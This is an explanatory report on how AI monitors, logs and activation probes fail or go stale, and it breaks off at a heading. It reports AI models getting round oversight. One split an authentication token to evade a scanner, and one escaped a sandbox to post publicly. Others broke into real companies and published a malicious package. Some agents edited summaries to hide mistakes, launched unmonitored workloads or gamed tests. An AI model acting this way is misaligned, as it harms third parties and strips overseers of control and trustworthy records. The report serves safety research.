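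OpenAI found that its existing controls did not cover some combinations of actions. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work on its own for very long periods. While solving a problem, the model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions, and it tried to recover them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them, and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never received the whole token. It wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

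In a second incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the contest's instructions asked for a submission on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model was running in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then made the public submission. A monitor that judged the attempts in that hour one by one might have mistaken many of them for ordinary troubleshooting.

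OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole run as it develops. This monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of environments in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity.

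That is encouraging, but OpenAI gave no detection rate, and the replay covered situations in which OpenAI already knew the model might misbehave. The "low severity" label also needs care. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill. The command had no effect only because it timed out, so the monitor's failure to catch it was no less serious. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but it relies partly on the same safeguards to know that.

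*PASTABench* (2026) observes that checks that judge whole runs usually give a verdict only after the run has ended. It collects 1,139 multi-turn runs and marks two turns in each, the one where the first sign of risk appears and the one where continuing would lead to irreversible harm. An alert is most useful between the two. In the batch example, a blocking monitor that keeps a running total could stop the second batch, while one that reads the finished transcript can only report the 362 excess deletions after they have happened.

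A monitor that judges each run as a whole, rather than each step, can fail in the same way. If the agent spread the nine batches over nine separate tasks, each run would be within the limit, and the monitor would pass them all.

### When the monitor repeats the agent's mistake

Reading the full record of a long run takes a lot of work, and the agent's own account is often a poor substitute. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model 4,799 questions about what happened during 37 coding tasks. The model answered 92.7% correctly when given the full record of a task, 73.6% when given everything displayed in the terminal, and 52.0% when given only the agent's reports to the user. In one task, the agent had worked out that certain users could get a server error after changing their password, but it never conveyed this in its progress reports.

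Two human annotators estimated that more than half of the lost information concerned things the reports mentioned, but in too little detail to answer the question. The agents answered 93.6% of the questions when Xu and colleagues asked them directly. A monitor that can question the agent could therefore recover much of what the reports leave out, if the agent answers honestly.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) measured omission more simply. Across 5,115 sessions, reports mentioned an average of 9.4% of the actions the agents had taken. Some omission is inevitable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. But a monitor that reads only the report has only the evidence the agent chose to include.

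A monitor that also reads the record may still not check the agent's claims against it. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) examined mistakes that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, made when judging whether web-browsing agents had completed their tasks. One agent opened the wrong product page but reasoned that it was the right one, and the judge accepted this. Another failed several times to filter a list and then declared success, and the judge repeated that the agent had applied the filter.

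*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measured how well judges detect such false claims of success. It used AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a higher failure score to a randomly chosen false success than to a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On one benchmark, none of the five judge models scored above 0.65 with any prompt tested, even when given the full specification of the correct outcome. On another, where the judge received only a list of the agent's calls to other software, GPT-4o scored at most 0.537.

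The judges did even worse at telling false successes from honest failures, in which the agent admitted that it had not finished. Their AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30, so they usually gave the higher failure score to the agent that had admitted failing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest judge highlighted in the study, dates from 2025, and current models may do better.

Agents' explanations can still be useful to a monitor. *EPISTEME* blocks a shell command until the model has declared the kind of action and the reason for it, then compares the declared kind with the files that changed. Bobadilla and colleagues tried this on coding tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Two models cheated in 49 of 400 completed runs. In 44 of those, human raters found that the agent had disclosed the cheating in its stated reasons, for example by describing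 a plan to replace a formula with a table of the answers the tests expected.

The actual effects contradicted the agents' declarations in only three runs, and the agents had disclosed the cheating in all three. Contradictions were rare partly because Bobadilla and colleagues let the software assign a fixed label to any edit made with the file tools, so those edits could never contradict a declaration. Even so, the 90% exposure rate depended on the agents' candour, and an agent with a reason to hide its cheating might disclose much less.

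These findings fit the 2025 experiment in which a monitor caught more test-gaming when it read the agent's reasoning. A monitor should give more weight to an agent's admission of a violation than to its claim of success, because an innocent agent would seldom write such an admission, but a mistaken or dishonest agent would also claim success. The judges in these studies often did not make this distinction. A model's reasoning has also misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

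A monitor may also share the agent's mistakes without reading any explanation, if the two are similar models. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested monitors for leniency on four sets of coding and tool-use examples. Monitors missed risky or incorrect actions more often when the action appeared as the model's own earlier turn in the conversation than when a user presented it in a new conversation. Stating that the same model had produced the action did not by itself cause the effect. This favours separate deployment, since a monitor that receives the transcript as outside input avoids this particular bias even if it runs on the same model as the agent.

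Giving the monitor a fresh conversation does not remove errors that it and the monitored model both learned in training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models agree when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes grow more similar as their capabilities rise, after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Neither result comes from monitoring agents, but they suggest that replacing a weak monitor with a stronger one may make its errors more similar to those of a strong agent.

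A monitor catches fewer violations if it tends to misread the same cases as the agent. If each misreads 10% of cases and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that the monitor misreads a case the agent has misread is 0.1 + 0.9ρ. That is 10% if the errors are independent and 55% if ρ is 0.5. Violations that start with a misreading, such as taking long-inactive accounts for test accounts, all come from the cases the agent got wrong. So when ρ is 0.5, a monitor that is right 90% of the time on a random sample would catch only 45% of these violations. The calculation doesn't apply to violations like the split token, where the model's reasoning described the control it was evading.

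Adding a second monitor from another developer may help less than it seems to. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three developers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If two monitors each miss 20% of violations and their misses are independent, both miss only 4%. If their misses were as strongly correlated as those forecasting errors, adding the second monitor would reduce missed violations only from 20% to about 16%.

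## What happens when the system changes and the monitor does not?

The new archive tool made the company's monitor outdated, although the monitor itself had not changed. Other changes to a system can do the same, and each tends to make a different part of a monitor outdated.

| What changes | What becomes stale | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Activation probes, alarm cut-offs, a classifier's training data | The new model's activations differ, so the same harmless request gets a higher score |
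| System prompt (the agent's standing instructions) | Rules, the monitor's own instructions | The company now lets the agent delete accounts at a customer's request, and the monitor still reports these deletions as violations |
| Tools | Event formats, rules | An update renames the "query" field to "statement", and a rule that searches "query" for deletions never matches again |
| Permissions | Rules | The agent gains access to the billing system, for which nobody has written rules |
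| Memory | Rules that judge one task at a time | The agent saves a note that an engineer approved a clean-up, and relies on it weeks later for a different one |
| Users' requests | Alarm cut-offs, training data | Before an audit, engineers ask for ten times as many deletions as usual |

Some of these changes cause false alarms, which people notice because they have to deal with them. The renamed field is more dangerous because the rule never matches, so it returns "no violation" on every run, just as it would if the agent were behaving well. Memory and users' requests can also change without a release, so there is no obvious time to retest the monitor.

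Researchers have paid little attention to this question. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) sorted 262 papers on validating agents by each paper's main concern. They counted 105 on agents' behaviour and only 14 on whether evidence about an agent stays valid over time.

### Averaging a value that drifts

An example from state estimation, the study of how to infer a quantity from noisy readings, shows how a monitor's reported uncertainty can shrink while its error grows. Suppose a monitor is designed to treat a quantity as constant. Each reading equals the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the quantity is constant, the best estimate is the average of all *n* readings, and its uncertainty is 1/√*n*. After 100 readings, the monitor reports an uncertainty of 0.1.

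But suppose the true value starts at zero and rises by 0.1 per step. After 100 steps it is 10, while the average of the readings is about

0.1 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) / 100 = 5.05.

The estimate is about 5 too low, which is 50 times the reported uncertainty. After 400 steps it is about 20 too low, and the reported uncertainty has shrunk to 0.05. The formula for the uncertainty uses only the number of readings, so their values cannot make it grow.

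The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking quantities such as a vehicle's position, has the same weakness if its model leaves out a change. It updates its estimate with each reading:

new estimate = old estimate + *K* × (reading − old estimate)

The gain *K* is the weight of the newest reading. For a quantity assumed constant, the *n*th reading has *K* = 1/*n*, so the hundredth counts for only 1%. Engineers say a filter diverges when its errors become much larger than its own calculations predict. *Divergence in the Kalman Filter* (Schlee, Standish and Toda, 1967) describes the problem for filters that estimate spacecraft orbits. One cause is a fixed model of a changing system, the third on McCann's list.

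An engineer can allow for change that the model doesn't describe by adding a variance *q*, known as process noise, to the filter's uncertainty at every step. *K* then settles at a constant value instead of shrinking towards zero. With *q* = 0.01, the estimate in the example lags the true value by about 0.95 instead of 5, but the reported uncertainty is only 0.31. With *q* = 0.1, the lag is 0.27 and the reported uncertainty is 0.52, which is larger than the lag. Adding process noise also makes the estimate noisier. If the quantity is actually constant, the typical error with *q* = 0.1 is about 0.4, four times that of the plain average.

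A statistical monitor can do much the same by giving recent weeks more weight when it calculates the normal number of deletions. But it will then adapt to slow misbehaviour too, so if the agent's unapproved deletions gradually increase, the monitor will soon count each new level as normal.

The other remedy is to test whether prediction errors, the differences between the readings and the filter's predictions, are larger than expected. If the model is right, the errors should average zero, with a standard deviation of about 1. In the example, the errors grow by 0.05 per step. By step 40, the last ten average about 1.8, but if the model were right, that average would be within about 0.6 of zero 95% of the time. The test shows that the model is wrong but not what changed, and it works only if the change affects the readings. It can't be used on a rule that searches a renamed field, because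 the rule makes no predictions.

### Why detecting change differs from detecting failure

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) tested fixed monitors against many deliberate changes. In the study, AI agents wrote programs that then ran without a model choosing each step. The five settings were the arcade games Seaquest and Kangaroo, the survival game Craftax, a simulated online service that needs more or fewer servers as demand changes, and AppWorld, a set of simulated apps from which the program compiles a daily report. The agents revised their programs over repeated trials and kept the versions that did the task better. In some formats, they also had to write checks on the conditions their program relied on.

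Cao and colleagues then froze the programs and changed the environment, for instance by altering what an action does or delaying an observation. To keep the test fair, sessions that had seen neither the programs nor their results wrote all but nine of the changes, and a change counted only if the task was still possible. Each program ran ten times under each change. A program counted as failing if it kept less than half its original performance, and a monitor counted as missing the failure if it raised an alarm in fewer than half of those ten runs.

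Here the surroundings changed while the program stayed the same, but a monitor's model of normal behaviour is out of date just as it is when an agent is updated. The study's "general monitor" learned from 20 normal runs of each program. It recorded the usual ranges of generic statistics, such as how often each type of object appears, and the lowest normal success count where the program could observe one. It raised an alarm whenever a run fell outside those ranges.

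The general monitor missed 3% of 295 failures in Seaquest, 12% of 34 in Kangaroo and none of 46 in the service task. Cao and colleagues had revised two earlier versions, which missed 42% and 20% of failures in Seaquest, before settling on this one. The final version did much worse in AppWorld, where it missed about 60% of failures because the changes affected formats and nested data that it didn't record. It also did poorly in Craftax, where it raised alarms on 68% of days when nothing had changed.

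The Seaquest results show how differently the monitors treated harmful and harmless changes.

| Monitor in Seaquest | Alarms when the program failed | Alarms when the program still worked | Alarms with no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General monitor | 97% | 73% | 3% |
| Its success count alone | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| Monitor the agent wrote when asked | 75% | 8% | 1% |
| Program's own checks (20 of 40 programs) | 48% | 23% | 21% |

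The program kept at least half its performance after a change in 705 cases, and the general monitor raised an alarm in 73% of them, so only 36% of its alarms after changes indicated a failure. An object that moves faster than usual puts a run outside the ranges the monitor learned, whether or not the program copes with it. Records of normal runs are enough to detect a change, but detecting a failure also requires a way to measure the program's success.

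Where the program could observe its success, a one-line rule worked well. It raised an alarm when the success count fell below half its normal average. Among the programs with checks, the rule missed 7% to 9% of failures in Seaquest, Kangaroo and the service task, and raised false alarms on at most 11% of working cases. AppWorld has no such count, and the company's monitor often lacks one too, because a clean-up that deletes paying customers looks as successful as any other.

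The programs' own checks failed because a check that never applies raises no alarm, and the renamed field causes the same problem. One Seaquest program checked that reaching a diver added one to the number of divers on board. After a change made divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check never applied and rescues fell to zero without an alarm. Alarm ranges based only on how often each check was contradicted missed 61% of failures. Adding the usual number of times each check was confirmed cut that to 15%. The company could likewise raise an alarm when a rule that normally matches 200 events a day matches none.

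Telling the agent what the checks were for also helped, at least for the strongest model. When the instructions said that the agent would be called back only if a check broke, new Seaquest programs written by OpenAI's Codex missed 6% of failures instead of 69%. Three open models given the same explanation in AppWorld still missed 84% to 100% of failures.

The general monitor's needless alarms may be worth tolerating if responding to them takes few resources. Cao and colleagues replayed ten-day deployments of the service task, in which an alarm called the agent back to repair its program. The general monitor called the agent back in 83% of deployments, and the program's own checks did so in 42%. The general monitor still preserved more of the service's value unless each call used up more than the value of 3.7 days of successful work.

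### Reusing a probe on a new model

When a model is updated, two parts of a probe can become less reliable: the weights that turn activations into a score, and the cut-off for flagging a prompt. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured both effects across 16 updates of public language models. They trained each probe on the old model to recognise harmful prompts, set its cut-off to flag 1% of harmless ones, and applied it unchanged to the new model.

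The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons, mostly between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. Among nine other comparisons, nearly all between models that had already been instruction-tuned, the rate doubled in two and fell by more than half in one, an update of Mistral-7B-Instruct. With that update, the share of harmful prompts flagged dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%. If *c* were 0.95, the share of all violations that the monitor flags would fall from 70% to 35% with no change in the logs.

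Yet AUROC, which measures how well the probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, never changed by more than 0.0058. As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the cut-off is 2.33 above their average, so that 1% exceed it. An update that raises every score by 1.3 would put 15% of harmless prompts above the cut-off without changing the ranking. In the real updates, the spread of the scores often changed too.

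Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found a similar pattern in four model families. The probes could still rank prompts after both instruction tuning and distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's output. But they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones.

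Other probes also lose their ranking ability. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested four kinds of probe on two models after 12 updates. Quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning caused drops of that size in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Across all the updates, probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cases. The figure was 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Retraining a probe on the new model's activations recovered a median of 98% of the loss, so the information was usually still in the activations, but the old probe no longer detected it.

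The studies may disagree partly because their probes read different tokens. Duan's probes read only the last token of the formatted prompt, while Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that probes transfer well from a base model to its final version at the positions of the text being judged, but less well at the position where the model forms its answer. Duan also counted results from six layers of each model, whereas Shire and Kim's main results come from the layer that worked best before the update.

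A different probe design may reduce the problem. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests probes that describe an input by its similarity to a set of reference examples instead of by its raw activations. On one model, the average loss after updates was between 0.1 and 1.2 percentage points.

A probe's confidence is a poor warning that it has stopped working. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) added artificial noise to the inputs of a toxicity classifier until it did no better than chance. Its average confidence fell by only 14%, and it was highly confident in 72% of its mistakes. They acknowledge that real updates may behave differently. By their formula, the noise was also about 60% as large as the signal, so the result is little evidence of how often real updates break a classifier.

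### Changes that nobody announces

A company that rents a model may not know that the provider has updated it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 189 rented model services every hour for over four months. They sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities each model gave to its possible first tokens. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers reported a change only when the difference between consecutive days exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations and passed a fixed minimum. This is a version of the prediction-error test described above.

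Across 29 services, there were 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. None is confirmed. Two providers declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly, and two others didn't reply.

Many services do not return probabilities. To detect changes in those services, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts on which two answers are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model is enough to change which one is more likely. *You've Changed* (2025) instead compares linguistic features of text collected at different times.

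These tests detect change well but, like the general monitor, don't show whether the change matters. The probability method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which may not affect the monitor's accuracy. A company could still usefully run the tests on the model inside its monitor as well as on the agent's model. If it rents both models, the one inside the monitor may also have changed, even if nobody has edited the monitor.

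### When to retest, and what it costs

Duan recommends retesting probes by default after any fine-tuning, with a quick spot check after quantization. Shire and Kim's results suggest testing the cut-off after every model update, even if ranking looks intact. Changes to prompts, tools and permissions affect rules and event formats, so they need a different test. The company could check that the alarm sounds when the agent deletes a dummy account through each tool. This would have exposed both the renamed field and the unrecorded archive tool. Memory and users' requests change continuously, so tests for those changes have to run on a schedule.

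Noticing a change costs little. Chauvin and colleagues put the cost of the hourly probability check at $0.14 a year per service, compared with $146 to $332 for two older methods. Correcting a cut-off also takes little work. When Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each new model and recalculated the cut-off, the false-alarm rate returned to within 2% of its target in all nine cases. This required no new labels, but it doesn't guarantee that the detection rate will return to its old level.

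Measuring *d* takes more work because it requires examples that someone has confirmed as violations. If the true rate is 0.8, a test on *n* violations has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*). With 100 examples, the result is accurate to about 8 percentage points either way, and halving that margin takes 400. Duan used a model trained on features known before the update to predict which probes would degrade. When only 30% of the probes could be rechecked, choosing them with this model found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler methods did.

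Repair can sometimes avoid relabelling as well. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered half its lost AUROC or its AUROC rose above 0.70. Shire and Kim found that one version of this method still left false-alarm rates too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case they tried, so the cut-off needs testing again after the repair.

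Test material also goes out of date. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI took recent conversations with the previous model, had the new one write the final reply, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that 99.9534% of the new model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, compared with 99.9441% for the old model. That difference is less than a hundredth of a percentage point and could easily come from the labelling. OpenAI uses such estimates mainly to look for large increases in bad behaviour. It cautions that they describe one point in time, because the traffic and its own processing and evaluation systems drift and production conditions are hard to recreate.

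The same document shows why a worse test result needs investigation before anyone adjusts the monitor. Monitors that read the model's reasoning did worse overall on GPT-5.4 Thinking than on GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI inspected the apparent false alarms in two groups of tests and concluded that the monitor had correctly flagged the model's use of a hint. The scoring counted this as an error because the hint had not changed the answer in the expected way. On impossible tasks, however, the monitor did miss more cases.

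Medical regulators already expect some of this planning. Mirto and colleagues cite final guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration on "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make to an AI-enabled device and explains how it will test each one. The company could write a similar plan for its agent, listing the monitor tests that must pass before a new model, tool or permission goes live.

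## Where have monitors and logs disagreed with AI systems in production?

Most of the failures described so far come from experiments or from an invented company. Several organisations have also published real cases in which a log or monitor gave an inaccurate account of what an AI system did on computers, in documents or on roads. Anthropic has published the most detail, including how its monitors would have judged the same events.

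### Break-ins recorded in unread transcripts

Anthropic tests how well its Claude models can hack by giving them capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside firm, Irregular, built some of these exercises. Anthropic's prompts told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

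Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six of the runs. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and 15 outside systems ran it. In the sixth, an internal research model couldn't reach its intended target and broke into a real company's web application instead.

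The transcripts recorded all of this, but Anthropic didn't learn of it for months. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The six runs were among 141,006 that Anthropic later searched, or about one in 23,500, and sampling is a poor way to find events that rare. A random 10% sample of those runs would have had a 53% chance of containing none of the six, and a 1% sample a 94% chance.

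Missed events, the first cause on McCann's list, explain much of this, since most transcripts never reached a monitor. An incomplete model of the system also contributed. Anthropic and Irregular both thought the exercises were not connected to the internet. A monitor designed on that assumption could have treated every outside computer as part of the simulation, just as the false assumption about the test database led the monitor to pass the second engineer's run.

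Anthropic discovered the incidents only after OpenAI announced on July 21, 2026, that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic began reviewing its own transcripts on July 23 and had found all three incidents by the next day. The earliest was from April, so the evidence had been stored for about three months. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions either. PyPI's security systems had removed the malicious package within about an hour, but Anthropic learned of that attack only from its own review.

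Even a fairly slow monitor could have intervened. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 reached the internet at around its 30th action but published the package at around its 1,400th. An alert within 30 minutes, OpenAI's target for its own monitoring, would probably have left plenty of time to prevent publication.

### The search that left some transcripts out

The July search, itself a kind of monitor because it read records and returned verdicts, also missed an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search, which an AI agent carried out, missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The transcripts contained a fourth break-in, by an early version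 of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. It was the oldest of the four incidents but the last to be found, about seven months after it happened.

In July, Anthropic had described the 141,006 runs as those in which Claude could have obtained internet access, which made the number look like a complete count. The results could not have shown that the count was incomplete, because transcripts the search missed did not appear in them, even as unread.

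In the fourth incident, a failed command could also have served as a warning. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it another machine's network address. It recognised that the task was now impossible and issued an abort command, which failed because Anthropic's evaluation software was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times. It eventually found a route to the internet, entered a third party's machine, gained administrator access with a password it found there, and read one person's personal information. The session ended only when the model used up its token budget. An alarm for any run that continues after an abort command would have worked without anyone having to judge the model's intentions.

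Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as before, including training runs and the logs of subagents. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed those in a second scan. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

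Finding the four known incidents is a useful test of the search, but a small one. A search that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. All four came from the same partner's exercises, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like. For the 472 million transcripts that didn't get a second review, the result depends entirely on the first scan, so it provides little evidence about misconduct that left no sign of internet access.

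### Replaying the incidents through other monitors

Anthropic also ran the first three incidents through monitors that had not been watching at the time.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking classifiers, given the actions only | over 40% of turns flagged | over 40% of turns flagged | over 40% of turns flagged |
| Claude Code's auto-mode classifier | 66% of actions blocked | 55% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked |
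| Offline monitor, given the whole transcript | about 1% of actions flagged | about 50% of actions flagged during the attack | incident flagged, but only because the model described the harm |

Anthropic deploys the hacking classifiers with its public models to stop users from carrying out attacks. The classifiers would have ended all three sessions within the first 7,000 tokens because the instructions describe a hacking exercise. They would also have ended runs in which the model stayed inside the exercise, so, like the monitor that flagged every deletion, they would not have distinguished violations from permitted work. Anthropic leaves them out of these evaluations because they flag so much.

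Claude Code's auto mode checks each proposed action before it runs. It did badly on the research model's run, possibly because it was instructed to allow the normal activities of a capture-the-flag exercise, and this run looked unusually like a normal exercise. Such an exemption is safe only if the targets belong to the exercise. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model often responded to a block by trying a similar action, which auto mode also blocked. Anthropic thinks auto mode would have largely stopped that attack, but did only limited testing of how the models behaved after a block.

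After the incidents, Anthropic also built new monitors that block attempts to escape from a test environment. It reports that they reliably catch this behaviour, but it tested them only on failures it already knew about, as OpenAI did when it replayed its long-running model's misconduct.

The most worrying result came from the offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the event. This monitor is Claude Opus 4.8 with written instructions, followed by a second filter. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to treat the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

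Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions, so flagging even 1% of them would produce around 19 flags. Anthropic still concludes that the monitor would probably have missed the incident, perhaps because a few scattered flags aren't enough to make a run stand out.

This was verdict divergence, because the transcript contained much evidence against the model's claim. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident individually to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly treated about 1% of them that way during the incident. At one point it wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet, then decided that this probably wasn't.

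Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would not have worked in every case. In the research model's run, the monitor flagged the reasoning in which the model noticed and described the harm, but none of the tool calls or results, so it would probably have missed the incident without the reasoning. A company could run the monitor twice on each transcript, with and without the reasoning, and raise an alarm if it flags either version. That would have worked on these three incidents, but it would roughly double the compute needed and produce false alarms from both readings.

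### Anthropic's mistake about what the models believed

Anthropic's investigators initially made much the same mistake as the offline monitor. In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had mostly attacked real systems because they believed those systems were simulated. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Six weeks later, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

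Anthropic changed its view partly because of experiments in which it edited the transcript and reran the model from the edit. It added evidence that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45%. If a sincere belief in the simulation had been the main reason for the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

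The belief may still have had some effect. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", in which a model reads the evidence selectively to justify its actions. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading, and tests of the model's internal activations gave only weak support either way.

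Mythos 5's answers also changed over the course of the run. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Mythos 5 acknowledged that they might in as many as 88% of its answers soon after it committed to its plan, but in only around 15% by about the 250th action. A monitor that read only the later part of the transcript would have gotten a more confident account than the model gave when it made the decision.

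The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question implied that nobody in charge would read the answer. It did so in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when asked for a private note. Xu and colleagues found that coding agents usually answered correctly when asked about their work. Together, these results suggest that agents' answers about their work are less dependable when they concern the agents' own misconduct.

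The research model's transcript also misled Anthropic about what the model usually does. It accurately recorded one run in which the model identified its target as real and stopped by itself, and in July the company gave this as one reason for cautious optimism about newer models. When Anthropic later reran the model from that moment, the model stopped in only about 5.5% of reruns.

The September account has weaknesses too. It relies heavily on language models to classify Claude's answers, and Anthropic couldn't check all of their classifications. The day after publication, the company corrected two details, including a claim that the research model had penetrated several neighbouring systems, when it had penetrated only one. METR's investigation should provide an outside check. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that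 METR may question employees and see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR published a report on Anthropic in November, but according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it covers the company's AI research and is separate from the investigation of the break-ins.

Anthropic has also reported that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct alerts from its automated monitors as false positives. The monitors look for flaws in the environments where the company trains its models, such as tasks that a model can pass by cheating. The dismissals kept flawed environments in use for longer than necessary. A better detection rate would not have solved this problem, because the monitors had already flagged the flaws. By the spring of 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them.

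### OpenAI's unmonitored tenth of a percent

OpenAI published figures for a much larger monitoring system in March 2026. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that the company had monitored its internal coding agents for five months, over tens of millions of runs. The monitor, a GPT-5.4 Thinking model, read each conversation in full, including the agent's reasoning, within 30 minutes of the conversation ending. It raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest severity level.

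Less than 0.1% of the traffic went unmonitored. If that share applies to runs, the monitor did not cover up to 10,000 of every ten million. Even if "tens of millions" means only 20 million, the monitor raised at most one moderate alert per 20,000 runs. If the unmonitored runs resembled the rest, monitoring 10,000 of them would be expected to raise at most half an alert, so the gap would matter little.

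But the unmonitored runs came mainly from custom or local setups, where unusual permissions and missing safeguards seem more likely. If problems were 100 times as common there, the same 10,000 runs would have produced about 50 alerts if monitored. Even a 0.1% gap in Anthropic's July search would have left out 141 runs, more than the total number in which a model is known to have broken into a real system.

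The figure also covers only internal coding work. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, so even monitoring every coding agent would not have guaranteed that the evaluation was monitored.

IT Brief UK reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others that employees might have missed. This is good evidence that the monitor catches what employees notice. But violations too subtle for employees to notice may also be harder for the monitor to detect, so it could catch a much smaller share of all violations. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how many violations the monitor misses in real traffic.

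The absence of top-level alerts also applies only to the models in use at the time. By July, OpenAI had described the long-running model that split an authentication token to get past a scanner.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reports that OpenAI found in October 2026 that some workloads its agents launched had run without monitoring, even though the agents themselves were monitored.

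In some other cases, the agent altered part of the record. Agents on long tasks often condense their earlier work into a summary and continue from that. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI found 27 instances in which an unreleased model had edited such summaries, sometimes to set aside its usual constraints. Separately, GPT-5.6 Sol changed summaries during training in ways that covered up mistakes. A monitor that receives only the summary would be judging a record the agent had rewritten, while one that also keeps the original conversation can compare the two.

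### Missing entries in Microsoft's logs

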